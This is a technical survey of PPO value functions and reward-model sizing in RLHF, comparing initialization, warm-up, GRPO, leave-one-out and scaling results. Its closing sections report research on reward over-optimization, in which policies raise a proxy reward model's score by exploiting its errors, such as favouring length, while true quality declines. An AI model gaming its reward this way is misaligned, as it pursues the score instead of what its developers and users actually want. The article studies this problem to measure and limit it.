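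*VAPO* also sets the policy's λ according to the length of the answer, l, using the formula λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 l). This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.95 for one of 400 and 0.9975 for one of 8,000. The weights on later errors add up to 5% of the answer's length, so an early token's advantage depends mostly on what happens in the next small part of the answer. The value function has to estimate how that part will affect the final result. Replacing the formula with a fixed setting lowered accuracy to 45%.

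Both papers show that starting the value function from a copy of the reward model's weights can ruin a training run even when the reward is sound. But they study long mathematical reasoning, where the bias from the copied weights can build up over thousands of tokens, and they don't show that InstructGPT had a similar problem with its much shorter answers. Neither paper varies the size of the reward model, so they cannot establish whether a 175B model is a worse starting point than a 6B one.

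### Starting from the supervised model

A developer can avoid the reward model's outputs by starting the value function from the supervised model, with a new output layer. Comparisons of the two approaches have produced conflicting results.

In the 7B experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, results were similar whether the value function started from the reward model or from the supervised model with a random output layer. The choice mainly affected the early stage of training, and PPO seemed able to adapt the value function in either case.

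*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) found that starting the value function from the reward model worked better than starting it from the supervised model. The value function's loss was higher for the first few rounds but consistently lower after about 20, and the policy received higher rewards. The report suggests that the loss was high at first because scoring answers differs from predicting rewards. The reward model's knowledge of what people prefer may still have helped once the value function had adapted.

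InternLM2's developers started the value function from the reward model's inner layers but not its output layer. This removes the scale and zero point of the reward model's scores while preserving much of what it has learned about answers. Doing so might help if the scores have drifted far from zero, but it would help less if unstable training had damaged the inner layers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting the new output layer with small random weights or zeros, because large weights produce very inaccurate predictions and very large advantages. In a wide network, even weights that look small can produce large predictions. If a layer has d inputs of size 1 and its random weights have a standard deviation of 1/√d, its first predictions typically differ from zero by about 1 whatever the value of d, which is as large as the checker's reward in the ByteDance experiments.

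With zero weights, every prediction starts at 0. If the developer has centered the rewards on 0, this is a reasonable first guess for an average answer. In the four-token example, it gives advantages of 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, so training pushes all four tokens in the right direction, though the value function's predictions don't yet reflect which tokens mattered most.

### Warm-up, clipping and normalization

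Whatever weights the value function starts from, it can be trained for a while before the policy changes. InternLM2's developers trained it for 50 rounds with the policy frozen, and *VAPO* used 50 steps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that training the value function first made PPO more stable, and recommends doing this instead of gradually raising the learning rate.

A brief warm-up may correct only the scale of the predictions. Yuan and colleagues saw the value function's loss fall quickly at first and then more slowly. They think the value function adjusts to the range of the rewards in the fast phase and learns which tokens lead to better answers in the slow phase. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value function began to overfit after 100 steps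 of pretraining.

Developers also commonly give the value function a higher learning rate than the policy so that it can keep up with the policy's changes. The rate was twice the policy's in both ByteDance papers, about three times in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* and five times for InternLM2. A higher rate helps the value function recover faster from a bad initialization, but the policy still trains on bad advantages in the first rounds.

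Value clipping removes the incentive to move a prediction more than a set distance from its old value in one round, much as PPO's main clipping does for the policy's probabilities. This protects a good value function from an unusual batch, but it can slow the correction of a bad one. With the limit of 0.2 used in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a prediction that has to rise from −5 to 1 would need about 30 rounds. Those are a small part of the study's roughly 1,950 rounds, but they include all the early policy updates.

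Reward normalization subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps rewards on a similar scale throughout training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* combined it with clipping of extreme rewards and found that this made PPO more stable. Looser clipping gave higher rewards but not necessarily better answers. Just dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference.

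Normalizing rewards can make a value function copied from the reward model less accurate at first. Suppose raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and an answer scores 4.5. Its normalized reward is 1, but the copy still predicts 4.5 at the last token, which would have been exactly right without normalization. The method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* avoids most of this problem by pretraining the value function before PPO begins.

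*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* tested a variant that rescales the rewards in each batch without changing their average. The policies wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. This difference in preference largely disappeared among summaries of similar length, so rescaling had a clearer effect on length than on quality.

### Training a value function without a reward model

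*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) proposes removing the separate reward model and training a value function directly on the human comparisons. The value function is then frozen and used to guide the policy, so PPO does not need to train it further. The paper argues that no new information about human preferences arrives after data collection ends, so deriving a value function from a learned reward model should add nothing that direct training could not provide.

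This removes the mismatch between finished and unfinished answers, but a frozen value function cannot adjust as the policy changes. As the "Canberra" example showed, the correct prediction for a partial answer depends on the policy, even when human preferences stay the same. A frozen value function will therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, and with λ below 1 its errors will bias the updates.

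Value pretraining keeps the value function up to date, and OpenAI had enough compute for it. Fifty rounds with InstructGPT's batch size would have taken 25,600 additional answers, a tenth of the number used for PPO. Value pretraining could have corrected the value function's misleading outputs at earlier tokens, but it would also have required another fine-tuning run with a 175B network. If networks of that size were unstable when trained to score answers, they might also have been unstable when trained to predict those scores.

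## How large the value function needs to be

The value function needs to be the same size as the reward model only when developers copy one from the other. If they start it from the supervised model or another pretrained model, they can choose its size separately. A smaller model from the policy's family is convenient because it usually splits text into the same tokens as the policy.

OpenAI trained a good 175B policy with a value function of only 6B parameters, about 3% as many as the policy had. But Ouyang and colleagues did not report varying the value function's size on its own, so their work doesn't show whether a larger one would have helped. More recent experiments vary it, mostly on mathematics problems.

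### Small value functions for larger policies

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 policies with value functions as small as 0.6B. All the networks started from pretrained base models, so no value function was a copy of a reward model. A single 0.6B value function was enough to improve an 8B policy, even without warm-up, but ordinary PPO with a value function as large as the policy did better.

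A single 1.7B value function that had worked for the 8B policy could not reliably train the 14B policy, but replacing it with a 4B value function restored learning. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a larger policy requires a value function with some minimum capacity, partly because larger models write kinds of reasoning that a small value function has rarely encountered.

This minimum is probably not a fixed share of the policy's size. The 1.7B value function that failed had 12% as many parameters as its policy, four times the share OpenAI used. The 14B runs also trained on hard questions and reused each answer for four updates, so policy size may not be the only reason for the failure.

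The published settings for the 4B and 8B policies use λ = 1, so a small value function's errors add noise to the updates but no lasting bias. These errors might do more harm with λ = 0.95.

### Why two small value functions can beat one

Averaging two value functions reduces error only if they make different mistakes. If each prediction has an error with variance σ², and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

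σ² (1 + ρ) / 2.

With uncorrelated errors, averaging halves the variance. With a correlation of 1, it changes nothing.

Liu and colleagues trained two value functions, made from the same Qwen3 model, on the same answers. Their predictions were almost identical, and the second network added little. The two initially differed only in their new output layers, whereas value networks in robot control start from random weights, so all their weights differ.

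They then divided the answers to each prompt between the two value functions. If a prompt has 32 answers, each value function trains on 16, so both train on every prompt but with different answers. Dividing the data without regard to the prompt would be riskier, because one value function could train on far more answers to certain prompts than the other. Liu and colleagues warn that the resulting disagreements can become unstable and, in extreme cases, make the policy collapse.

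Dividing the answers between two value functions adds no information. If each one learned only the average reward for its 16 answers to a prompt, the mean of the two averages would equal the average over all 32. The benefit must therefore come from how the networks learn.

Memorization is one possible explanation, though the paper does not test it. The published algorithm updates the value functions on a batch before calculating that batch's advantages. A network that has started to memorize an answer's reward will predict a value close to it, which shrinks the advantage toward zero. When the answers are divided between two networks, only one of them has just trained on each answer, so averaging the two preserves more of the advantage.

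The method's policy update also skips the 20% of tokens where the two predictions agree most, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. The entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping several next tokens likely, skips the 20% where the predictions disagree most, because many of these tokens are filler words that don't affect the reasoning.

The full method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with the 4B policy and by about 3% with the 8B and 14B policies. With the 14B policy, two 4B value functions gave the best results, about 3 points above GRPO. Even two 1.7B value functions produced substantial gains. These comparisons include both uses of disagreement, so they don't isolate the effect of having two small networks. In a separate test, going from one value function to two clearly helped, but adding more brought no comparable gain.

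Peak memory was about 20% lower than with ordinary PPO, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, replacing a 14B value function with two 1.7B ones would cut the memory for the policy and value functions from 448 GB to 278 GB, or 38%. The measured saving is presumably smaller because activations and text generation also use memory.

### Whether larger value functions predict better

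A small value function may be enough for learning, but a larger one may work better. Liu and colleagues paired an 8B policy with two value functions at each of four sizes, and the policy's peak score rose steadily with their size. They recommend using the largest value functions that fit in GPU memory. However, peak scores don't reflect any later decline, and the researchers acknowledge that testing more random seeds would make their conclusions more robust.

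Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, measured value functions' predictions directly and found that larger models were not reliably more accurate. They trained value functions from 0.6B to 14B to predict a frozen 8B Qwen3 policy's success on mathematics problems. To estimate the correct prediction for a partial answer, they had the policy finish it several times and averaged the rewards. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data for each size and repeated every set-up with ten seeds. The average error was very similar at all sizes, but results at any one size varied sharply with the seed.

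Shan and colleagues suspect the usual design is the problem. An ordinary value function makes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Working out whether a partial solution will succeed can take many steps that depend on each other, and adding parameters adds few such steps. They therefore built a value function that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and its accuracy improved more with size.

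The theoretical argument relies on specially constructed problems that a single pass cannot solve in general, so it does not prove that ordinary mathematics problems are too hard for a 14B network. But the measurements make it doubtful that a larger network alone would fix poor predictions.

The two results are compatible, because a larger value function might adapt faster to a changing policy without making better predictions for a frozen one. The trend in peak scores could also be partly due to chance, given how much the seed affected Shan and colleagues' results.

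Value functions can work with very large policies. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained them for policies from 1.5B to 397B parameters. The two largest policies, at 35B and 397B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. At 397B, PPO-style training with a value function averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for a modern variant of GRPO.

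Shen, Cheng and colleagues had to change the training recipe to achieve this. Early in training, the new output layer produced much larger gradients than the rest of the network. A common safeguard shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds 1, so one oversized part also shrinks the gradients for all the other layers. They raised this limit to 10, so that a gradient of length 100 is divided by 10 instead of 100. They also gave the output layer small starting weights and froze the attention layers during value pretraining. They pretrained on answers from policies of different strengths, because the initial policy rarely produced answers that were both long and correct.

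These results weaken the idea that a value function for a very large policy must be unstable. They do not directly test OpenAI's problem, because these value functions did not start from reward models trained on human comparisons.

### Giving the value function more to read

A small value function can also predict better if it gets more information. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the value function other answers to the same question. The paper calls this method πPPO, for privileged-information PPO, because the policy does not receive those answers.

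For each prompt, the policy generates eight answers and a checker marks each as correct or incorrect. When the value function evaluates one answer, its input also includes one correct and one incorrect answer from the other seven, both labeled. If the other seven are all correct, the input includes two of them. If they are all incorrect, it includes two of them plus the correct final answer.

Suppose a partial solution contains the step (x − y)² = (x + y)² − 2xy. An ordinary value function has to know enough algebra to recognize that the last term should be −4xy. A value function that also sees the labeled answers can compare the step with one that led to a correct result and one that did not. Those answers also give it some evidence of how often the current policy solves this problem.

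The extra text does not bias the policy update, because the policy writes the other answers independently of the token it chooses next in the answer being evaluated. Liang and colleagues use λ = 1, so the value function's errors at later tokens add no bias either.

They measure the quality of the predictions by explained variance:

1 − (variance of reward minus prediction) / (variance of reward).

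Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the same number everywhere, and negative for predictions worse than a constant. The table compares πPPO with ordinary PPO. Accuracy is averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Policy | Method | Value function | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | PPO | 4B | 0.446 | 43.5% |
| 4B | πPPO | 4B | 0.692 | 50.3% |
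| 4B | πPPO | 0.6B | 0.655 | 47.8% |
| 8B | PPO | 8B | 0.564 | 47.9% |
| 8B | πPPO | 8B | 0.659 | 51.6% |
| 8B | πPPO | 1.7B | 0.632 | 49.9% |

With the extra text, a 0.6B value function predicted rewards better than an ordinary one almost seven times its size, and the policy was also more accurate. Using smaller value functions still lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 1.7 points. The smaller versions also beat DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, which reached 46.2% with the 4B policy and 49.3% with the 8B policy.

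Most of the gain comes from labeling the answers and including both a correct and an incorrect one. Removing the labels lowered accuracy with the 4B policy and value function from 50.3% to 44.1%. Using two correct or two incorrect answers instead of one of each lowered it to 43.6%, about the same as ordinary PPO.

The value function has to process more text, since the extra answers can add as many as 8,192 tokens. Doubling the text roughly doubles the computation, but a 0.6B network processing twice as much text still needs far less computation than a 4B network processing the answer alone.

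Better predictions from the value function do not always produce a better policy. On two benchmarks that cover subjects beyond mathematics, ordinary PPO scored about one point higher with a small value function than with one as large as the policy, although the small one explained less variance.

Training settings can matter more than size or extra text. *T1* (2026), a report on training a model for long tasks in a computer terminal, measured explained variance in test runs with a 27B model. It was −39, far worse than a constant prediction, when the value function's learning rate was ten times the policy's, and 0.11 when the rate was 20 times the policy's.

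### Larger value networks in robot control

Outside language models, larger value networks have often made reinforcement learning worse. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the networks of a standard algorithm for simulated robots from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. Performance fell as plain networks grew, but it kept improving with size when the networks used a different architecture.

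That architecture rescales the robot's sensor readings to a common range and normalizes the values inside the network. It also has residual connections, which add a layer's correction to its unchanged input. Lee and colleagues argue that these features favor simple functions, which makes a large network less likely to overfit. Enlarging the value network produced most of the benefit, and enlarging the policy network helped little.

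*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such architectures have not fully resolved the overfitting and instability of value networks. It reports lower value loss and better performance with low-rank adaptation, the idea behind LoRA.

A value network can overfit because the policy supplies poor data, even if the network is not too large. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, left the value networks unchanged and cut the policy's weights to as little as 1% of the original number. Performance fell, and the value networks overfitted more and predicted rewards that were too low. A policy of the original size also did worse when trained on data that small policies had collected, which suggests that the decline was largely due to the data.

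Mastikhina and colleagues used an algorithm that trains two value networks and takes the lower prediction, to guard against overestimates. They recovered much of the lost performance by taking the average or the higher prediction instead. Liu and colleagues also found that the average worked better than the lower prediction for language models.

Pretrained language models probably avoid some of these problems. A robot's value network usually starts from random weights and has to learn what its inputs mean while the policy keeps changing the data. A language model already represents text in useful ways, so it mainly has to learn to make predictions from those representations. It also has residual connections and normalization, which the plain robot networks lacked.

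The training targets also differ. The robot algorithms train value networks repeatedly on stored experience, with targets that include the networks' own predictions, so errors can compound. With λ = 1, a language model's value function learns from the rewards that answers actually received. Pretraining still does not guarantee a good value function, as the variation Shan and colleagues found between seeds shows.

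### Replacing the value function with other answers

Several newer methods, including GRPO and the leave-one-out method (RLOO), need no value function. They estimate the expected reward for a prompt by having the policy answer it multiple times.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1. GRPO subtracts the average, 2, from each score to get 3, 1, −1 and −3, then divides these by the standard deviation, √5 or about 2.24. The leave-one-out method subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score and does not divide.

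| Answer | Score | GRPO advantage | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 2.33 | −1.33 |
| D | −1 | −1.34 | 3.00 | −4.00 |

Both methods make answers A and B more likely and C and D less likely. For K answers with rewards r₁ to r_K, the leave-one-out advantage of answer i is

r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1) = K / (K − 1) × (r_i − average of all K rewards).

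The leave-one-out method excludes an answer's own reward from its baseline, so the baseline does not depend on that answer and the estimate of the policy gradient stays unbiased. With four answers, the resulting advantage is 4/3 of the difference between the answer's reward and the group average. Lambert points out that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives the same advantages up to this constant factor.

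Both methods remove the effect of the reward model's arbitrary zero point, even if it differs between prompts, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts their average by the same amount.

GRPO also removes the scale of the scores, which can be a disadvantage. Scores of 2.03, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.97 give the same GRPO advantages as 5, 3, 1 and −1. If the reward model can't reliably rank answers with such close scores, GRPO turns the reward model's random errors into full-sized updates. The leave-one-out advantages for the first set would be only 0.04, 0.013, −0.013 and −0.04.

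OpenAI's stability argument from 2022 does not apply to either method, because neither has a value function to initialize with the reward model's weights. A badly trained reward model can still give wrong scores.

Removing the value function also removes most of the memory argument against a large reward model. By the earlier count, a 175B policy, its frozen reference copy and a frozen 175B reward model need 3,500 GB, only 7% more than the 3,258 GB for OpenAI's set-up with a 6B reward model and a 6B value function. The developer still has to train the larger reward model.

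GRPO works with either a learned reward model or a checker that marks answers right or wrong. Many recent training runs for reasoning use a checker and have neither a reward model nor a value function. But dropping the value function does not by itself remove the need for a reward model in RLHF.

### What the group average cannot do

GRPO and the leave-one-out method give every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose answer D opens with 200 tokens of correct explanation and then makes a serious mistake. Under GRPO, all its tokens get an advantage of −1.34, including the correct ones. With an accurate value function, the opening tokens would get an advantage near zero and the mistake would get a large negative one.

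This makes the advantages less precise, but not consistently wrong. If the same opening also appears in good answers, its positive and negative advantages tend to cancel over many samples. But long answers rarely share exact openings, so the useful signal can take a lot of data to emerge.

The group average also requires several answers to every prompt, and training has to wait for the slowest one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested training with only one answer per prompt. The methods they tried without a value function had to compare each answer with the batch average, which doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. At 35B, two such methods improved at first and then declined, with best averages of 70.4% and 67.4% on seven benchmarks. Training with a value function reached 80.9%.

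Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger ones, GRPO matched PPO runs that relied only lightly on the value function's later predictions and often outperformed those that relied on them heavily. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. With its training compute included, the value function was worth having at small compute budgets but brought diminishing returns at larger ones.

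*Le Critique* (2026), which proposes ways to improve value functions for language models, says that methods without a value function often outperform those with a poorly fitted one. Developers therefore need to check a value function's predictions before making it larger.

### How far the results apply to RLHF

Most of the evidence on value function size in language models comes from tasks with checkable answers, not from learned rewards. A single step can determine whether a mathematical solution earns a reward, so predicting its success may require much of the ability needed to solve the problem. A reward model's score for an ordinary answer may depend more on tone, length and format, which a small network can recognize early in the answer. A 1.7B value function that is too small for a 14B policy in mathematics might therefore be large enough in RLHF.

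Learned rewards could also be harder to predict, because the value function has to estimate a continuous score, including any arbitrary differences between prompts, rather than the probability of a correct answer. A value function copied from the reward model starts with much of this information, whereas a small pretrained model has to learn it from the policy's answers. This may partly explain why OpenAI's 6B value function worked with such a large policy.

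πPPO would need changes before it could work in RLHF, because people's preferences do not divide answers into correct and incorrect. A developer could show the value function a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer with their reward model scores. Liang and colleagues did not test this, and their finding that labels matter suggests that inaccurate scores would make the extra text less useful.

A better value function helps the policy find the tokens that raise the reward. With a reliable checker, those tokens lead to correct answers, but with a learned reward model they may raise the reward only because the model is wrong, so the policy could over-optimize sooner. GRPO does not prevent this, because it trains the policy to raise the same reward.

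## What a larger reward model gains

With any training algorithm, the policy can learn only what the reward model rewards. A larger reward model might pick the preferred answer more often on unseen comparisons. It might also let the policy train for longer before the true quality of its answers starts to fall, which matters more for the finished policy but is harder to measure.

### Early measurements of accuracy

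Stiennon and colleagues (2020) reported that, for summaries, doubling a reward model's size raised its held-out accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. Askell and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic found that reward models needed fewer human comparisons after training on votes from public forums. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that this early work had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested the models on the same kind of data.

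Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covered a much wider range. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On comparisons about helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the model adds 0.5 percentage points and doubling the data adds 1.0. If the formula holds beyond 52B, going from 6B to 175B adds about 2.4 points, and collecting five times as many comparisons adds about the same.

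The summarization data may explain why the two groups disagree about whether size or data matters more. When Bai and colleagues trained on those data themselves, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggested that this might be related to the 6B model that had written the summaries. If an average gain per doubling includes such a jump, it overstates the gain from doubling model size above or below that range.

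Meta reported in 2023 that Llama 2's larger reward models were more accurate than its smaller ones trained on the same amount of data, and that accuracy was still rising as the company added comparisons.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

No reward model, however large, can reliably predict a single vote on a question that splits people evenly. If a share m of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair, a model can predict one person's vote with accuracy of at most m. Two people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)².

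InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, the majority share m would be 0.84, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, and a perfect reward model would predict a labeler's choice 84% of the time. But if people were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree just as often, and a perfect reward model would be right only 73% of the time. Any other mixture puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. OpenAI's 6B models reached 72.4%, so a larger model could have gained at most about 12 points, and possibly almost nothing.

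A reward model can still be a better judge than its accuracy on single votes suggests. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, but slightly more often with the largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' votes. One likely reason is that a model trained on many people's votes averages out individual quirks.

Predicting which answer people prefer also becomes harder as the policy improves. One of Anthropic's reward models was 74% accurate on pairs of answers from the initial language model. Its accuracy fell to 70% on pairs in which an earlier reward model had picked the best of several answers, and to 67% on pairs that came mostly from policies trained with reinforcement learning. This last group most resembles the answers the reward model has to score during further training.

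### Where size helps most

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using vote counts as the preference label. They made a single pass over the data with the same learning rate at every size. The 72B run had a gradient spike after about 12.6 million pairs, but the loss dropped at the same moment and the spike quickly subsided. They interpret this as the model finding a better way to represent preferences.

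The benefit of size depended on what the tests measured. The loss fell steadily with more data and larger models on tests that contained answers with inserted factual errors, or well-written answers that missed the question. Larger models improved on more of the tests of mathematics, programming and factual questions with verifiable answers, while small ones improved little or not at all. On tests of subjective preference, neither size nor data produced a clear trend.

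Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Style had less influence on the scores from their larger models, but some of the subjective tests favored longer or richer answers. Disagreement between people may also contribute, because the choice between two acceptable answers depends partly on taste, unlike the correctness of a proof.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found steady gains with size among reward models from 7B to 72B. In other settings, the gains can shrink at smaller model sizes. *SoliReward* (2025) trained reward models to judge generated videos and found that going from 1B to 8B raised accuracy by up to 5 points on videos unlike the training data, but only modestly on familiar ones. Going from 8B to 14B added little. The 14B model also left smaller gaps between its scores for good and bad unfamiliar videos, which the paper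 suggests may be due to overfitting.

During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data, so a test on data similar to that training data may understate the benefit of a larger reward model.

### Small models with better data

Better data can help more than a much larger network. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a series of reward models of up to 8B parameters on 26 million curated comparisons. The table gives the average of two test scores for the series and for an older Skywork model.

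| Reward model | Starting model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 58.7 |
| New series, 0.6B | Qwen3 | 68.8 |
| New series, 1.7B | Qwen3 | 72.1 |
| New series, 4B | Qwen3 | 74.9 |
| New series, 8B | Qwen3 | 76.2 |
| New series, 8B | Llama 3.1 | 82.5 |

The smallest new model beat the older one by 10 points with less than a tenth of its parameters. The score rose by almost 24 points between the two 8B models built on Llama 3.1, with no change in size. Within the Qwen3 series, a thirteenfold increase in size raised the score by 7.4 points.

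The starting model mattered nearly as much as size, since Llama 3.1 scored 6.3 points higher than Qwen3 at 8B. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that reward models built on Qwen3's reasoning models did consistently worse than those built on the older Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The paper suggests that training focused on mathematics and code made the newer models less suited to judging general preferences. A developer who moves to a larger model from a different family may therefore lose accuracy.

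The source of the comparisons matters too. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On the benchmark RewardBench, it scored 84.4% when trained on StackExchange, 77.0% on Reddit and 69.0% on Quora.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, compares models even further apart in size. An 8B reward model from the Skywork series picked the better answer in 69.97% of pairs, against 69.77% for a 235B language model. The 235B model was a generative judge, which writes its verdict as text instead of outputting a score from a dedicated layer. It was only prompted to judge, whereas the 8B model had trained on millions of comparisons, so the result is weak evidence of what a 235B model could do with the same training. The 235B judge did beat a 7B generative judge by about 3 points.

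### Why accuracy is not enough

A more accurate judge can still be a worse source of rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained generative judges to compare stories, then used them to train policies. A 32B judge provided the gold ratings. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered immediately. But the policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

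They also saved one 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. These rankings depend on the gold judge, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, they suggest that accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence about a later policy's answers. Researchers learn more by optimizing a policy against the judge and measuring the result independently.

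### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

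The researchers then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. They used PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without updating the policy.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, the results fit

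R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

In both formulas, α describes how strongly optimization improves the answers, and β how strongly over-optimization counteracts that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with proxy size, and β again fell. Larger reward models therefore weakened over-optimization in both cases.

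The peak for reinforcement learning is where the slope of R(d) is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gain of βd*. Because β appears inside an exponential, reducing β slightly can move the peak a long way. The values below are invented and assume α = 1.

| KL divergence (d²) | Gain with β = 0.5 | Gain with β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
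| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 54.6 | 0 | 1.48 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the peak gain by 32% and lets the policy move almost three times as far in KL divergence before quality falls. At a KL divergence of 54.6, the policy trained with the weaker reward model is no better than when it started, while the policy trained with the stronger one keeps most of its gain. At a KL divergence of 1, the two reward models are equally good, so a developer who stops training early might see no benefit from a larger reward model, even though it would have allowed much more training.

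The exact position of the peak depends on the choice of formula, and other formulas can fit about as well. Gao and colleagues warn that theirs probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula fit well, but a curve of the best-of-n type had a similar error. That curve peaks at α/(2β), which moves much less than the original formula's peak when β changes.

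### What the coefficients may mean

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a proxy's score can be wrong. In the simpler one, the score equals true quality plus random noise. Suppose both follow a normal distribution and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality. An answer that scores 1 point above average is then, on average, only 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, points above average in true quality. This kind of error makes the policy's gain smaller than its score implies, but it cannot make quality fall, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

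The fall happens only if the proxy's errors get worse on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think that such errors account for most of β, and they interpret the decline in β as reward models get larger as a gain in robustness.

They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, the lower validation loss that OpenAI reported for 175B reward models implies that a policy could have trained against them for longer, but estimating how much longer would require a figure for that loss. The largest reward model in the experiment had 3B parameters, half the size of the one OpenAI chose.

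More data also reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. With more, all of them improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a much better one.

Collecting comparisons on the new policy's answers can also postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer retrains the reward model k times, with each round covering an equal share of the distance d, both d* and the peak gain are k times as large. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. In the invented example with β = 0.5, two rounds would yield a peak gain of 2.72, compared with 1.79 from reducing β to 0.4. Those assumptions are optimistic, and in the simulated repeated training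 described earlier, the benefit began to level off after three rounds.

### Small reward models with large policies

Gao and colleagues found little evidence that a larger policy exploits a small reward model's weaknesses sooner. If it did, OpenAI's pairing of a 175B policy with a 6B reward model would be risky. They optimized a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same proxy of only 12 million parameters. The 6B policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score was nearly the same. A 3B proxy gave similar results.

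The 6B policy was 500 times the size of the smallest proxy, compared with a ratio of 29 at OpenAI. This is reassuring about OpenAI's choice, but the evidence covers only two policy sizes, and the larger was far smaller than 175B. The gold model also had only 6B parameters, so its scores could not reflect flaws or merits that only a stronger judge would detect.

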